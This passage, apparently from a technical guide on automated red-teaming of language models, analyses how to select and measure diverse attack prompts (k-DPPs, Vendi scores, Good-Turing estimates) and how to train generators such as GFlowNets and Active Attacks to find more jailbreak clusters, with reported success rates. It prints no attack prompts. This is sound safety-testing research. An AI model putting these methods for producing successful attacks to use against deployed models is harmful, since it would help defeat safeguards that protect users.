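The determinant includes the square of each prompt's quality, so the largest mode's advantage is raised to the eighth power for a set with four prompts from that mode, but only squared for a set with one prompt from each mode. In the late rounds of Tava's run with a learning target, prompts with the common opening succeeded 1.19 times as often as the others. The table shows the chance that four prompts cover all four modes when the largest mode has this advantage, and when its prompts succeed twice as often as the others.

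| Quality of the largest mode relative to the others | Similarity 0.999 | Similarity 0.99 | Similarity 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 65% | 9.6% | 0.5% |
| 1.19 times | 56% | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| Twice | 28% | 0.8% | 0.02% |

In the lopsided pool with variants at 0.95, the same two quality advantages lower the number of different prompts recovered from 15 to 11 and 5, respectively. With exact copies and k = 4, quality makes no difference, because every possible sample contains one prompt from each mode.

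Quality scores can also counteract the imbalance between modes. If the team divides each prompt's squared quality score by the size of its mode, so that all four modes have the same total weight, the chance of covering all four at a similarity of 0.95 rises from 0.5% to 65%. The pool and the similarities are unchanged, which confirms that the unequal mode sizes cause most of the failure. However, the team needs to know which prompts form a mode, and a clustering method that splits the largest mode into many small clusters would undo the correction.

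Correcting for how often the generator writes each text is easier to compute, but it doesn't always remove the imbalance between modes. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* divides each text's quality by the probability that the generator writes it. If the 980 prompts were exact copies, this would cancel the repetition. Two copies of a text can never be selected together, but their weights add up, so after the correction each of the four distinct texts would have about the same total weight and, for k = 2, a 50% chance of appearing. But if the 980 prompts are different paraphrases, each of which the generator rarely writes, the correction treats them as 980 separate texts and leaves the imbalance in place.

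### Modes that overlap

Real modes are not orthogonal. Suppose prompts from different modes have a similarity of 0.77, the average Tava found between an untrained generator's prompts for different harmful behaviours, and prompts from the same mode have a similarity of 0.95.

Sets that cover all four modes then lose much of their advantage. Their determinant falls from 1 to 0.040, while the determinant of four prompts from the largest mode stays at 0.00048. A given set that covers all four modes is therefore only 84 times as likely as a given set of four near-copies, down from about 2,100 times. The overall chance of covering all four modes falls from 0.5% to 0.035%, and two thirds of all samples come entirely from the largest mode. In the lopsided pool, the k-DPP recovers about 5 of the 100 different prompts instead of 15.

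Five is still better than the one that random selection would find, but a team with 100 places might have expected more. Weighting the modes equally helps here too, raising the chance of covering the four overlapping modes from 0.035% to about 35%.

### Embeddings with fewer dimensions

The example also gives every near-copy its own direction of variation, which would require about 1,000 dimensions for the pool of 1,000 and 10,000 for the larger pool. The embedding models in *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* have 384 or 1,024 dimensions.

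This makes almost no difference when there are four places to fill. If the variations of all the near-copies share 380 directions equally, their total weight stays the same, and three places can't use up that many directions. The chance of covering all four modes at 0.95 is therefore still about 0.5%.

A sample of 100 prompts can begin to exhaust the directions along which the variants differ. In the lopsided pool with unrelated modes and a similarity of 0.95, an embedding with 384 dimensions raises the number of different prompts recovered from about 15 to between 18 and 19. If the variants differed along only 20 directions, the k-DPP would recover 79 different prompts. Once the sample contains enough variants to span those 20 directions, another variant adds almost no volume, so the k-DPP fills the remaining places with prompts that differ in some other way.

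The number of ways the variants differ therefore matters, as well as their average similarity. Variants made by changing a few words in a template may leave plenty of room in a k-DPP's sample for other ideas, while free paraphrases with the same average similarity leave much less.

### Variation that doesn't matter

A further assumption is that small distances mean small differences in what a prompt tests. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* checked something similar for solutions to school mathematics problems. It compared two edits of each solution, one that changed only the wording or formatting and one that changed the final answer. With the embedding model used for selection, the wording or formatting edit moved the vector further in about 95% of comparisons. When the second edit changed an arithmetic operation instead of the answer, the figure was about 65%.

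A one-line instruction telling the embedding model to represent the answer and the arithmetic lowered these figures to 85% and 16%, fixing the second problem but leaving most of the first.

For a red team, an embedding like this would make near-copies look more varied than they are, which raises ε, and would place some prompts that test different things very close together. In the mathematics experiment, the researchers used a k-DPP to pick ten solutions to each problem and compared every pair in which both solutions stated a final answer in the required format. In 64% of these pairs, the solutions gave the same answer by the same method and differed only on the surface, compared with 79% for ordinary sampling. This is only a rough measure of the k-DPP's effect, because the comparison used one pool per method and the two methods sampled from the model at different temperatures. But it does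 show that near-copies can fill most of a sample even when the k-DPP is sampled exactly.

### Modes missing from the pool

Everything so far concerns modes with at least one prompt in the pool. If the generator writes a certain kind of prompt with probability p, and writes its prompts independently, the chance that N prompts include none of that kind is

(1 − p)^N.

If the generator produces a particular idea with probability p = 1 in 10,000, a pool of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing it, and a pool of 10,000 has a 37% chance. A 95% chance of including it at least once requires a pool of about 30,000. If there are 50 different ideas this rare, a pool of 10,000 will miss about 18 of them.

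A larger pool is therefore more likely to contain rare modes, but it doesn't help the k-DPP choose them. The benefit shrinks as the generator narrows. If training lowers the probability of an idea from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, a pool of 10,000 misses it 90% of the time, just as a pool of 1,000 did before.

The two risks also combine. Suppose an idea has p = 1 in 10,000 and the pool otherwise resembles the lopsided one, with variants at 0.95 and unrelated modes. On average, the pool contains one prompt with this idea, but it may contain none or several. Allowing for that, the idea has about a 13% chance of reaching the final 100, compared with about 1% under random selection.

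In the experiment with database queries, which measured both losses on real model output, most of the loss for these questions happened before selection. Each question had two or three valid readings, and a query counted as covering a reading if it returned exactly the right result. Pools of 200 queries covered between 32% and 42% of the readings on average, depending on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 1, enlarging the pool from 25 queries to 200 raised the share only from 31% to 38%. From those pools, a k-DPP that picked three queries covered 24% of all the readings, or 53% of those in the pools. Three ordinary random samples from the model covered 51%.

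### What survives of the diversity guarantee

A k-DPP still guarantees that exact copies never appear together. When all prompts have equal quality, a set whose prompt vectors are all at right angles is at least as likely as any other. In the four-mode pool with a within-mode similarity of 0.95, a given set that covers every mode is about ten times as likely as a given set with one near-copy pair. A prompt from one of the rare modes is, on average, about eleven times as likely to enter a sample of four as a prompt from the largest mode.

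These comparisons are all between individual sets or prompts. They don't put a lower limit on the chance of covering the modes, because that depends on how many sets of each kind the pool contains. A report that a test set "was drawn from a DPP" is therefore evidence that the selection favoured variety, but not that it covered the kinds of prompt in the pool.

Barthelmé and colleagues also call the repulsion of DPPs weak, for a different reason. They showed that, for DPPs that use a fixed set of k eigenvectors, a moderate number of independent draws, weighted by the inclusion probabilities, usually contains a complete DPP sample. For k = 100, their sampler needs about 519 such draws on average. Processes that enforce a minimum distance between points don't have this property in general.

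A different kernel can restore coverage in some cases. In the four-mode pool, always keeping the four eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues gives exactly one prompt from each mode, even at a similarity of 0.95, because it discards the eigenvectors that describe small variations. *Determinantal Point Processes for Coresets* (2018) builds a DPP of this type from polynomials and shows that it has a "rebalancing property" for large datasets. But this method works here because there are as many places as modes. With 100 places and four modes, the other 96 eigenvectors would have to come from the small variations, which all have the same eigenvalue.

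If the team can label the modes, it can require a fixed number of prompts from each. *Fair and Diverse DPP-based Data Summarization* (Celis, Keswani and colleagues, 2018) gives examples of image sets that are geometrically diverse but represent gender or race very unevenly. Its solution keeps the determinant but allows only sets that meet a quota for each group. Sampling exactly from this distribution is computationally intractable in general, so the paper uses a fast approximation, but its error bound assumes that the items within each group are varied, and those in a mode of near-copies are not. If the modes are at right angles to each other, the team doesn't need the approximation, because drawing a separate k-DPP sample from each mode gives exactly the right distribution.

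## Measuring whether the pool holds enough distinct prompts

A k-DPP returns k prompts from almost any pool, so a team has to check first whether the pool holds k prompts worth testing separately. Five checks apply to the prompts already in the pool, and other estimates cover those the generator has not yet written.

Invalid prompts have to be removed before the pool is measured, because gibberish scores as diverse on most measures. Tava, for example, counted only prompts of 20 to 1,499 characters that didn't open with a stock refusal. Duplicates should stay in at this stage, since several of the checks depend on how often each idea occurs.

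### Near-copies at several cutoffs

The quickest check is the share of pairs whose similarity exceeds a cutoff, but one cutoff isn't enough. In the four-mode pool of 980, 10, 5 and 5 prompts, with a similarity of 0.95 inside each mode, no pairs are above 0.95 and 96% are above 0.94. In real pools the share changes less abruptly, but the share above 0.95 alone can still miss most of the repetition. It is better to compute the share at several cutoffs, such as 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, and to read about twenty pairs near each one to see at what similarity two prompts start to test different things.

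The share of prompts with at least one near-copy can be high even when very few pairs of prompts are near-copies. If a pool of 10,000 prompts consists of 5,000 ideas written twice, every prompt has a near-copy, but only about one pair in 10,000 is a near-copy pair. That pool has enough distinct ideas for choosing 100 prompts.

Neither figure shows how many ideas there are besides the most common one. Almost all pairs are near-copies in both the four-mode pool and the lopsided pool of 10,000, which holds 101 different ideas.

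### Mean pairwise distance

Most diversity figures in red-teaming papers are based on mean cosine distance. It is 0.04 for the four-mode pool with exact copies and 0.09 with copies at 0.95 similarity. To interpret these numbers, a team needs a reference value, such as the 0.23 between an untrained generator's prompts for the same behaviour in Tava's first study.

A pool can have a high mean pairwise distance and still be very repetitive. Ten unrelated prompts copied 1,000 times each have a mean distance of 0.90, the same as 10,000 different prompts with a pairwise similarity of 0.1. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) gives a geometric example. Sixteen points in a unit square have the largest possible mean distance, 0.91, when they sit in four piles at the corners. Spreading them over the whole square lowers the mean distance to 0.71.

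Mean dissimilarity can rate a set as diverse even when it contains many near-duplicates. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) compared models that generate molecules. One model ranked among the most diverse by mean dissimilarity, although its output contained clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules.

### Cluster counts

Clustering comes closest to measuring what the team wants to know, the number of modes and their sizes, but the count depends on the similarity cutoff. For the four-mode pool at 0.95, a cutoff of 0.90 gives four clusters and a cutoff of 0.97 gives 1,000.

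A related count is the largest number of prompts that are all more than a chosen distance apart. Mironov and Prokhorenkova point out that this count falls to 1 if the distance is too large and rises to the number of distinct items if the distance is too small. Finding the exact maximum is also computationally intractable in general. A simple approximation is to go through the pool in random order and keep each prompt that is far enough from all those already kept. The number kept can't exceed the true maximum.

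Counting labels avoids the cutoff, but the result depends on the list of labels. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* counts filled combinations of risk category and attack style. It acknowledges that a different list of styles could change the scores, and leaves a systematic test of that to future work. Whichever method a team uses, somebody should read a few prompts from each large cluster and every prompt in the small ones. A clustering program is most likely to count an odd paraphrase as a new idea in the small clusters, which also matter most for the estimates of unseen modes.

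### The eigenvalue spectrum

The eigenvalues of the similarity matrix S, which leaves out quality scores, can reveal modes without clustering. Pasarkar and Dieng (2023) prove in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* that if a collection consists of exact copies of unrelated items, S has one nonzero eigenvalue per distinct item. Each of these eigenvalues divided by N equals the corresponding item's share of the collection. For the four-mode pool, these shares are 0.98, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005.

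When near-copies have a similarity of 0.95, the unnormalized eigenvalues drop from 4.8 for the smallest modes to 0.05 for the differences between near-copies. The drop is obvious on a logarithmic plot, and the number of eigenvalues before it is the number of modes.

In a large collapsed pool, the drop in eigenvalues can disappear. Suppose the lopsided pool of 10,000 has variants with a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and the embedding has 384 dimensions. The main idea and the 100 unusual prompts take up 101 directions, which leaves 283 for the differences between variants. Each of these has an eigenvalue of about 1.75, compared with 1 for each unusual prompt, so anyone looking for a drop would mistake the unusual prompts for noise.

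### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng turn the spectrum into a single number. They divide S by N, so that its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_N add up to 1, and compute

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i).

The negated sum is the Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the total is spread across the eigenvalues. The result is the effective number of distinct prompts in the pool, which ranges from 1 when all N prompts are identical to N when they are completely dissimilar.

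For the four-mode pool with exact copies, the entropy is 0.0198 + 0.0461 + 0.0265 + 0.0265, or about 0.119, and the Vendi score is exp(0.119) = 1.13. The pool is about as varied as one with 1.13 equally common modes. The three rare modes contribute little because the score weights each mode by its share.

The lopsided pool shows how misleading this can be for selection. If its 9,900 variants were exact copies, its Vendi score would be 1.11, which would rank this pool of 101 ideas as slightly less diverse than a pool of four.

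The Vendi score can also be far below the number of modes when the imbalance is mild. Friedman and Dieng examined two image generators that each produced all 1,000 classes of a test dataset. The generators scored 747 and 867, compared with 944 for the original data. Uneven class frequencies accounted for only part of the difference.

Pasarkar and Dieng address the problem of rare classes with a family of scores. The score of order q is

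(Σ λ_i^q)^(1/(1−q)),

and the ordinary Vendi score is the limit as q approaches 1. Lower orders give rare items more weight, and the researchers recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity. This works well for exact copies and badly for paraphrases, as the four-mode pool shows.

| Order q | Exact copies | Similarity 0.95 within modes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.15 | 720 |
| 0.5 | 1.52 | 68 |
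| 1 (ordinary Vendi score) | 1.13 | 1.93 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 1.15 |

At order 0.1, the score is close to four for exact copies, but for paraphrases it counts hundreds of tiny differences as if they were modes. An embedding with fewer dimensions limits this inflation, but the score is still about 278 if the differences are spread across 380 directions. Pasarkar and Dieng's examples also show low-order scores rising as members of a class become less alike. A low order is therefore safe only after the team has merged near-copies, or with a kernel built from labels.

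Even the ordinary Vendi score combines the balance between modes with the variation inside them. The 1.93 in the table is the product of 1.13 for balance and 1.71 for variation, by a rule that Friedman and Dieng prove for groups with no similarity between them. The score can therefore rise when prompts paraphrase each other more loosely, even if the pool gains no new ideas.

### Pool size and other criticisms of the score

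Vendi scores from pools of different sizes may not be comparable. In *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, Ospanov and Farnia (2024) computed the score for growing samples of photographs. The score had almost settled by 5,000 images with cosine similarity and 768-dimensional embeddings, but was still rising at 20,000 with a Gaussian kernel. They prove that the order-2 score settles for every kernel of this type, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but the order-2 score is even less sensitive to rare modes.

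Mironov and Prokhorenkova want a diversity measure for a fixed number of items to rise whenever any distance grows, fall when a copy replaces a distinct item, and change smoothly. None of the existing measures they examined has all three properties. In one of their examples, a point moves away from two others and the Vendi score falls from 1.941 to 1.916. Two of those points were already more than a right angle apart, which is unusual for prompts on related subjects, so this example is only a mild worry here. A larger determinant doesn't always mean that the items are further apart either, even at ordinary similarities. In their example, three items with similarities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 have a determinant of 0.278, and raising the 0.2 to 0.3 increases it to 0.312. *PLDiv* (2026), which proposes another measure, also lists the first property as one the Vendi score lacks.

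*Geometric Kernel Diversity* (Ban, Roh and colleagues, 2026) gives a measure that has all three properties for points in ordinary space and is quick to approximate. It places a mound of volume 1 over each point and measures the total volume the mounds cover, counting any overlap once. An exact copy adds nothing and a distant point adds almost 1, so the result doesn't depend on how often each prompt is repeated. That suits a red-teamer looking for rare ideas. But the user still has to choose the width of the mounds, σ. For two prompts at a distance r, the measure is 1 + r/√(r² + 4σ²). With σ = 0.1, two paraphrases with a cosine similarity of 0.95 count as 1.85 prompts. With σ = 1 they count as 1.16, but then two unrelated prompts count as only 1.58.

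The ordinary Vendi score is still useful for tracking one generator over time, if every measurement uses the same kernel and the same number of prompts. It is a poor guide to how many prompts to select.

### Estimating the modes not yet seen

A saturation curve shows whether reading more prompts still turns up new modes. The team puts the prompts in random order, plots the number of modes found against the number of prompts read, and averages over several orders. If a generator writes the four modes in the proportions above, 100 prompts contain 2.4 modes on average, 200 contain 3.1, 500 contain 3.8 and 1,000 contain almost all four. There are more modes to find while the curve is still climbing, and some may be missing even after it flattens, though these are rare. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) notes that extending such curves beyond the data seems to give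 good estimates, but that nobody has justified the practice theoretically.

Other estimates use the number of modes seen exactly once (singletons) and the number seen exactly twice. A sample with many singletons has probably missed many other rare modes. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces the method to a 1953 article in which I. J. Good reported on wartime codebreaking work with Alan Turing.

Suppose a reader sorts 200 randomly chosen prompts into ten modes containing 159, 21, 7, 5, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 prompts. Then n = 200, f₁ = 4 (the number of modes with one prompt) and f₂ = 2 (the number with two).

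| Quantity | Formula | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next prompt belongs to a new mode (Good–Turing) | f₁/n | 2% |
| New modes in 100 more prompts (Good–Toulmin, t = 100/200) | t f₁ − t² f₂ + t³ f₃ − … | 1.5 |
| Total number of modes (Chao1) | 10 + f₁²/(2f₂) | 14 |
| Total number of modes (coverage method) | 10/(1 − f₁/n) | 10.2 |

The two totals differ because the coverage method assumes that unseen modes are about as common as seen ones, which is wrong for a lopsided pool. Chao1 doesn't assume that, but *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies it to music, stresses that Chao1 estimates the minimum number of missing types. The true total could be much higher than 14.

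If the 200 prompts come from a pool of 10,000, the 2% also applies to the 9,800 unread prompts. About 196 of them should belong to modes the reader hasn't seen. Those 196 could all be variants of one idea or 196 different ideas, so it is too early to conclude that the pool has only 14 modes.

The team applies the same formulas to the whole pool to estimate how many new ideas the generator would produce next. The lopsided pool has 100 singletons among its 10,000 prompts, so each further prompt has about a 1% chance of being a new idea, and another 10,000 should add about 100. The four-mode pool has no singletons, so the estimate is zero new ideas.

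### Applications to language models, and their fragility

Researchers already use these estimates to judge how uncertain a language model is. They ask it the same question several times, group the answers by meaning, and estimate how many meanings it could have given. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses the coverage method for this. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) notes that counting only the observed meanings understates diversity when most classes are rare, and reports that correcting for this helped most when the fewest answers were sampled.

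*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) works through an example in which 15 answers to one factual question fall into six groups of 8, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share is 3/15, or 20%, close to the assumed true value of 21%, which the paper models as 21 further meanings. Chao1 estimates the minimum number of unseen meanings, and here it gives only 2.25, far below the assumed 21.

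With only 15 answers, one different result can change the estimates substantially. If one answer from the largest group had instead matched one of the singletons, the Good–Turing estimate would have dropped from 20% to 13%, and the Chao1 estimate of missing meanings to 0.67. Vipulanandan and colleagues propose a correction that pulls the Good–Turing estimate towards 50% when singletons dominate, but here it only raises the estimate from 20% to 20.4%. A red team with a pool of thousands can read more prompts to get a more stable estimate.

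When every group is a singleton, the coverage method divides by zero. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes a version that uses the eigenvalues of a similarity graph in that case. For a red team, a sample of only singletons probably comes from a preparation mistake. Grouping by exact text makes every paraphrase a singleton, and removing near-copies before grouping makes every mode a singleton. Either mistake makes a collapsed generator look inexhaustible. The formulas also assume that all prompts are drawn independently from the same source, so a team that has gathered prompts throughout training should apply the formulas to each stage separately.

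These estimates describe what this generator would write with its current instructions and settings. They don't cover how the target model can fail. If a generator keeps repeating one idea, it produces no singletons and a flat curve, and the estimate of zero new modes is correct for that generator. Counting one generator's output could not have revealed the failures that another generator found in the cross-test by Yun and colleagues.

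### Prompt length and conflicting measures

Embedding distance depends partly on prompt length. Before any training in Tava's first study, the shortest third of prompt pairs had mean distances of 0.24 to 0.26, and the longest third had 0.20 to 0.21. Training made the prompts longer, which could explain some of the lost spread. To check, Tava compared trained and untrained prompts within bands of similar length.

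| Run | Length after 24 updates, relative to untrained | Spread retained | Spread retained, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, run 1 | 1.89 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| First study, run 2 | 1.16 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| First study, run 3 | 2.07 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Second study, learning target | 1.4 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Second study, frozen target | 1.9 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Second study, half learning rate | 1.7 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

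All six runs still show a loss after the adjustment. But in the first study every adjusted interval extends above 0.75, so none of the runs would have met Tava's criterion for reduced diversity. The adjustment mattered even more earlier in training. Two thirds of the way through run 3, the spread was 0.79 without it, a loss of about a fifth of the variety, and 0.99 with it, almost no loss.

The adjusted figures are rough because the longest band has no upper limit, and at least 92% of the trained pairs fell into it late in runs 1 and 3. The size of the correction also doesn't follow the growth in length across runs. A team comparing two pools should at least report their average lengths and, if those averages differ much, compare pairs of similar length.

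Measures of wording can disagree with measures based on embeddings. In the second study, Tava compared the sets of three-word sequences in prompts for the same behaviour. The average distance between the sets started at 0.95 out of 1 and stayed within 4% of that value, while embedding spread fell in all three runs. Two prompts can follow the same template and share hardly any three-word sequences, so this measure was already near its maximum and revealed little about templates.

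Diversity measured by labels can even rise while prompts with the same labels become more alike. In one run from the first study, the mix of strategy families became more even. The sum of the squared family shares fell from 0.400 to 0.277, so the effective number of families rose from 2.5 to 3.6. Over the same period, the mean distance between prompts of the same family and behaviour fell from 0.208 to 0.130. Nobody labelled the strategies by hand in either study, so it is hard to say how much real variety was lost. When measures conflict like this, reading a random sample of prompts is more useful than computing another score.

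### Deciding how many prompts to select

The pool's capacity is the number of prompts in it that are worth testing separately. Comparing it with k takes four steps.

1. Count the modes among the valid prompts, using a cutoff that somebody has checked by reading pairs.
2. Choose m, the largest number of prompts worth testing from one mode. If a mode's prompts succeed half the time, five of them will all fail only 3% of the time, so m = 5 is plenty. If they succeed 10% of the time, it takes 29 to have a 95% chance of at least one success. These figures assume independent results, and near-copies tend to succeed or fail together, so extra variants are worth less than this suggests.
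3. Add up the capacity, counting each mode's size or m, whichever is smaller.
4. Compare the capacity with k, and use the singletons to decide what to do about a shortfall.

| Capacity | Saturation curve and singletons | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| At least k | Any | Select k prompts |
| Below k | Still rising, many singletons | Generate more prompts with the same generator and count again |
| Between half of k and k | Flat, few singletons | Select only as many as the capacity |
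| Below half of k, or a required category is missing | Flat, few singletons | Stop, and change how the generator produces prompts |

The halfway line is a judgement, and a team with expensive tests might set it higher. With m = 5 and k = 100, the four-mode pool has a capacity of 20 and a flat curve, so the team should stop and regenerate. A pool with 15 large modes and a flat curve has a capacity of 75, so the team should select 75 prompts and use the other 25 places for repeated runs. The lopsided pool has a capacity of 105, five from the large mode and one for each of the 100 different prompts, so it can fill all 100 places.

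Even if the pool holds enough distinct prompts, a k-DPP may not select them, because near-copies can crowd out the rare ones. Before starting the full test, the team should draw a few trial samples and count the modes in each. If the samples cover far fewer modes than the pool contains, the team needs to change the kernel or the selection method.

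## Getting a wider pool from the generator

When the pool has too few distinct prompts and reading more of them reveals nothing new, the team has to change how the generator writes. The team can change the requests or add other models immediately, but retraining the generator with a different reward takes longer.

### Remedies that need no training

The easiest way to add variety is to sample prompts from a checkpoint, a copy of the generator saved earlier in its training, because this brings back ideas that training made rare. In the earlier example, an idea's probability fell from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. Replacing half of a pool of 10,000 with prompts from the original model raises the chance that the pool includes that idea from about 10% to 42%.

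A different generator might supply ideas that the original model lacked, which no checkpoint of that model can do. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) tested how far generators overlap by training copies of a target model to refuse one generator's prompts, then trying other generators' prompts on those copies. They counted clusters of successful prompts from 1,024 attempts, using a similarity cutoff of 0.7. The generator Jailbreak-R1 found 75 clusters on the original target and 30 on a copy trained against a second generator. The second generator found 18 clusters on the original and 8 on a copy trained against Jailbreak-R1. Each still found about 40% as many clusters after the target was trained to refuse the other's prompts, so a pool drawn from both should cover more than either alone.

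A team can also write a separate request for each combination of risk category, style and type of user. Fourteen categories, 11 styles and five types of user make 770 combinations, and 13 prompts for each fill a pool of 10,000. This evens out the sizes of the modes. Uneven sizes caused most of the k-DPP's failures in the four-mode pool. Varying the risk category alone isn't enough, because Tava's generators often applied one template to many harmful behaviours.

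Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, built such a grid automatically. For each kind of failure they wanted to provoke, they asked a large model for 100 specific examples in one request and 20 styles in another, which gives up to 2,000 combinations. An 8-billion-parameter model then wrote prompts from these combinations without further training. Its successful prompts were slightly more varied, by mean cosine similarity, than those of the best generators trained from it, but only 34% of its prompts succeeded, compared with 85% for the best trained generator on the same kinds of failure. The researchers didn't isolate the grid's effect.

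The prompts in a cell can also stop matching its label. In that study, none of the prompts for some kinds of failure succeeded, because the automatically written requests no longer matched what the automatic check tested for. Someone should read a few prompts from each cell before counting it as covered.

The detail in each request also affects diversity and success. While training their own generator, Ding and colleagues compared requests that named only a harmful topic with requests built around an everyday situation. The bare topics gave twice the topic diversity (0.28 against 0.14), but only 7% of the resulting prompts succeeded, compared with 24% for the everyday situations.

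Asking for several candidates in one request keeps the earlier candidates in the model's context, so it can avoid repeating them. This recovers ideas that the model can produce but rarely writes first.

| Remedy | Variety it can restore | Variety it can't restore |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoints | Ideas that training made rare | Ideas the original model lacked |
| Other generators | Ideas that one model has and another lacks | Ideas missing from all of them |
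| A grid of requests | Neglected categories, styles and users on the list | Anything not on the list |
| Several candidates per request | Ideas the model seldom writes first | Ideas the model doesn't have |

A team that can run the judge over a very large pool may find more kinds of failure with an untrained generator, despite its low success rate. In the tests by Kwon and colleagues, an untrained model that had seen a few example prompts succeeded only 2.5% of the time, or about 26 times in 1,024 attempts. Those 26 successes fell into 21 clusters, while the second generator in the overlap test had about 960 successes in 18 clusters. At least 16 of the untrained model's clusters must contain a single prompt, so by the Good–Turing estimate its next success has roughly a 60% chance of starting a new cluster, compared with less than 2% for the other generator.

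### Novelty rewards and GFlowNets

The simplest change to training is a novelty reward, a bonus for prompts that differ from those the generator has already written. In tests by Kwon and colleagues, a generator rewarded only for success reached 3 clusters with a success rate of 92%. Adding the bonus gave 4 clusters, a gain smaller than the variation between runs, and cut the success rate to 37%.

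A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, instead learns to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) first applied the method to red teaming in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*. In the earlier example, where the two kinds of prompt succeed 60% and 50% of the time, about 55% of the prompts a GFlowNet writes are of the first kind and 45% are of the second, if both kinds contain the same number of possible prompts.

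That condition often fails. Each kind of prompt gets a share of the output proportional to the total reward of all its prompts, so a kind with a hundred times as many successful phrasings gets about a hundred times the share. A GFlowNet keeps a kind with a small advantage in reward from taking over the output, but it doesn't give every kind an equal share.

The reward that Lee and colleagues used also contains two settings that are hard to choose:

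R(x) = exp(average log judge score / β) × p₀(x)^(1/γ),

where p₀(x) is the original model's probability of writing prompt x. A small β sharpens the preference for high scores. With judge scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and β = 0.1, the first kind's share rises from 55% to 86%, if the original model writes both kinds equally often. Lee and colleagues warn that too small a β would lead the generator to exploit the judge's mistakes, and too small a γ would produce natural text that provokes no failures. To reduce this sensitivity, they added a second stage. They kept every prompt that passed thresholds for success and naturalness, went back to the original model, and trained it to imitate all of those prompts equally. This took less than 5% of the total training time.

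Training a GFlowNet means reducing the loss

(log Z + log p(x) − log R(x))²,

where p(x) is the generator's probability of writing x, and Z stands for the total reward of all possible prompts. If the loss is zero for every prompt, then p(x) = R(x)/Z, as intended. But no program can add up the reward of every possible prompt, so training has to estimate Z along the way, and a poor estimate makes training unstable.

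Stable-GFlowNet avoids Z by comparing prompts in pairs:

(log [p(x₁)/p(x₂)] − log [R(x₁)/R(x₂)])².

The unknown Z cancels, and Kwon and colleagues prove that the ideal generator is unchanged. They ignore pairs with nearly equal rewards, since the target's answers vary and a small difference may be noise. They also give no reward to a prompt whose least likely words are too improbable. The judge they used tends to give gibberish a score of about 0.2 to 0.3, and neither version of the GFlowNet found any successful clusters without some constraint on fluency.

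| Method | Clusters of successes in 1,024 prompts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Success reward only | 3 | 92% |
| Success and novelty rewards | 4 | 37% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 33 | 66% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 75 | 7% |
| GFlowNet | 18 | 94% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 134 | 93% |

Rainbow Teaming uses fixed language models to vary prompts stored in a grid of styles and topics. Jailbreak-R1 is a larger generator that the researchers didn't retrain for this target, so its row allows only a rough comparison. The GFlowNet here is the second generator from the overlap test.

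In separate tests, the largest gain came from replacing the original model's probability in the reward with the fluency rule, which raised the number of clusters from 14 to 67. Comparing prompts in pairs raised it to 108, and ignoring near-ties raised it to 121.

Cluster counts depend on the cutoff and the embedding model, but the refusal tests don't. After the target was trained to refuse Stable-GFlowNet's prompts, fewer than 1% of any other generator's prompts succeeded. Between 23% and 83% of Stable-GFlowNet's prompts still worked on copies of the target trained to refuse prompts from the GFlowNet, Jailbreak-R1 or Rainbow Teaming. Stable-GFlowNet's advantage was smaller on some targets that the generators hadn't trained against. On Gemma 3 4B, for example, it found 35 clusters and Rainbow Teaming found 31.

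### Making known failures stop paying

A generator tends to repeat the same prompts while they keep working. Active Attacks, a method by Yun and colleagues, removes the incentive to repeat them. In each round, the researchers train the generator against the current target and store the successful prompts. They then train the target to refuse everything found so far, reset the generator to its original state and begin again. After the last round, they train a fresh copy of the generator to imitate the prompts from all the rounds. Diversity stopped rising after about five rounds.

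Tava's generator still narrowed when its target was learning, but more slowly. It continued from its previous state after each change to the target, whereas Active Attacks resets the generator and keeps the old prompts. This may explain why the results differed, but the two studies also used different models and measures.

Yun and colleagues measured each method's coverage by training targets on its prompts and testing how well they resisted attacks from all the methods. They used four targets and 1,024 prompts from each method.

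| Source of the target's training prompts | Average share of attacks the target resisted |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Success reward only | 81% |
| Success and novelty rewards | 83% |
| GFlowNet | 91% |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 99.7% |

The test attacks included each method's own prompts, which probably helped every method a little. The paper also highlights a gain of more than 400 times in the cross-test between the last two methods, calculated by dividing 31.28% by 0.07%. But 0.07% of 1,024 prompts is less than one prompt, so that ratio is much less reliable than the gap between the two rates.

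The improvement barely showed up in cosine distance. In a test with a different judge, cosine distance rose from 0.47 for the plain GFlowNet to 0.53 with Active Attacks, a change about as large as the variation between runs.

Training the target further added 78 minutes to 22.5 hours, an increase of about 6%. But the method requires permission and access to train the target. A team without them can use a similar open model as a stand-in. Either way, the team should score the final pool on the original target, because the later rounds searched for failures in a changed copy.

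### Training for every cell of a grid

Quality-diversity training builds the grid into the generator's reward. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* describes a version that rewards a generator for matching a requested combination of risk category and attack style as well as for causing a failure. The method stores training examples for each combination separately so that common combinations don't crowd out rare ones. It also uses several generators, which it selects and varies over successive rounds so that they specialise.

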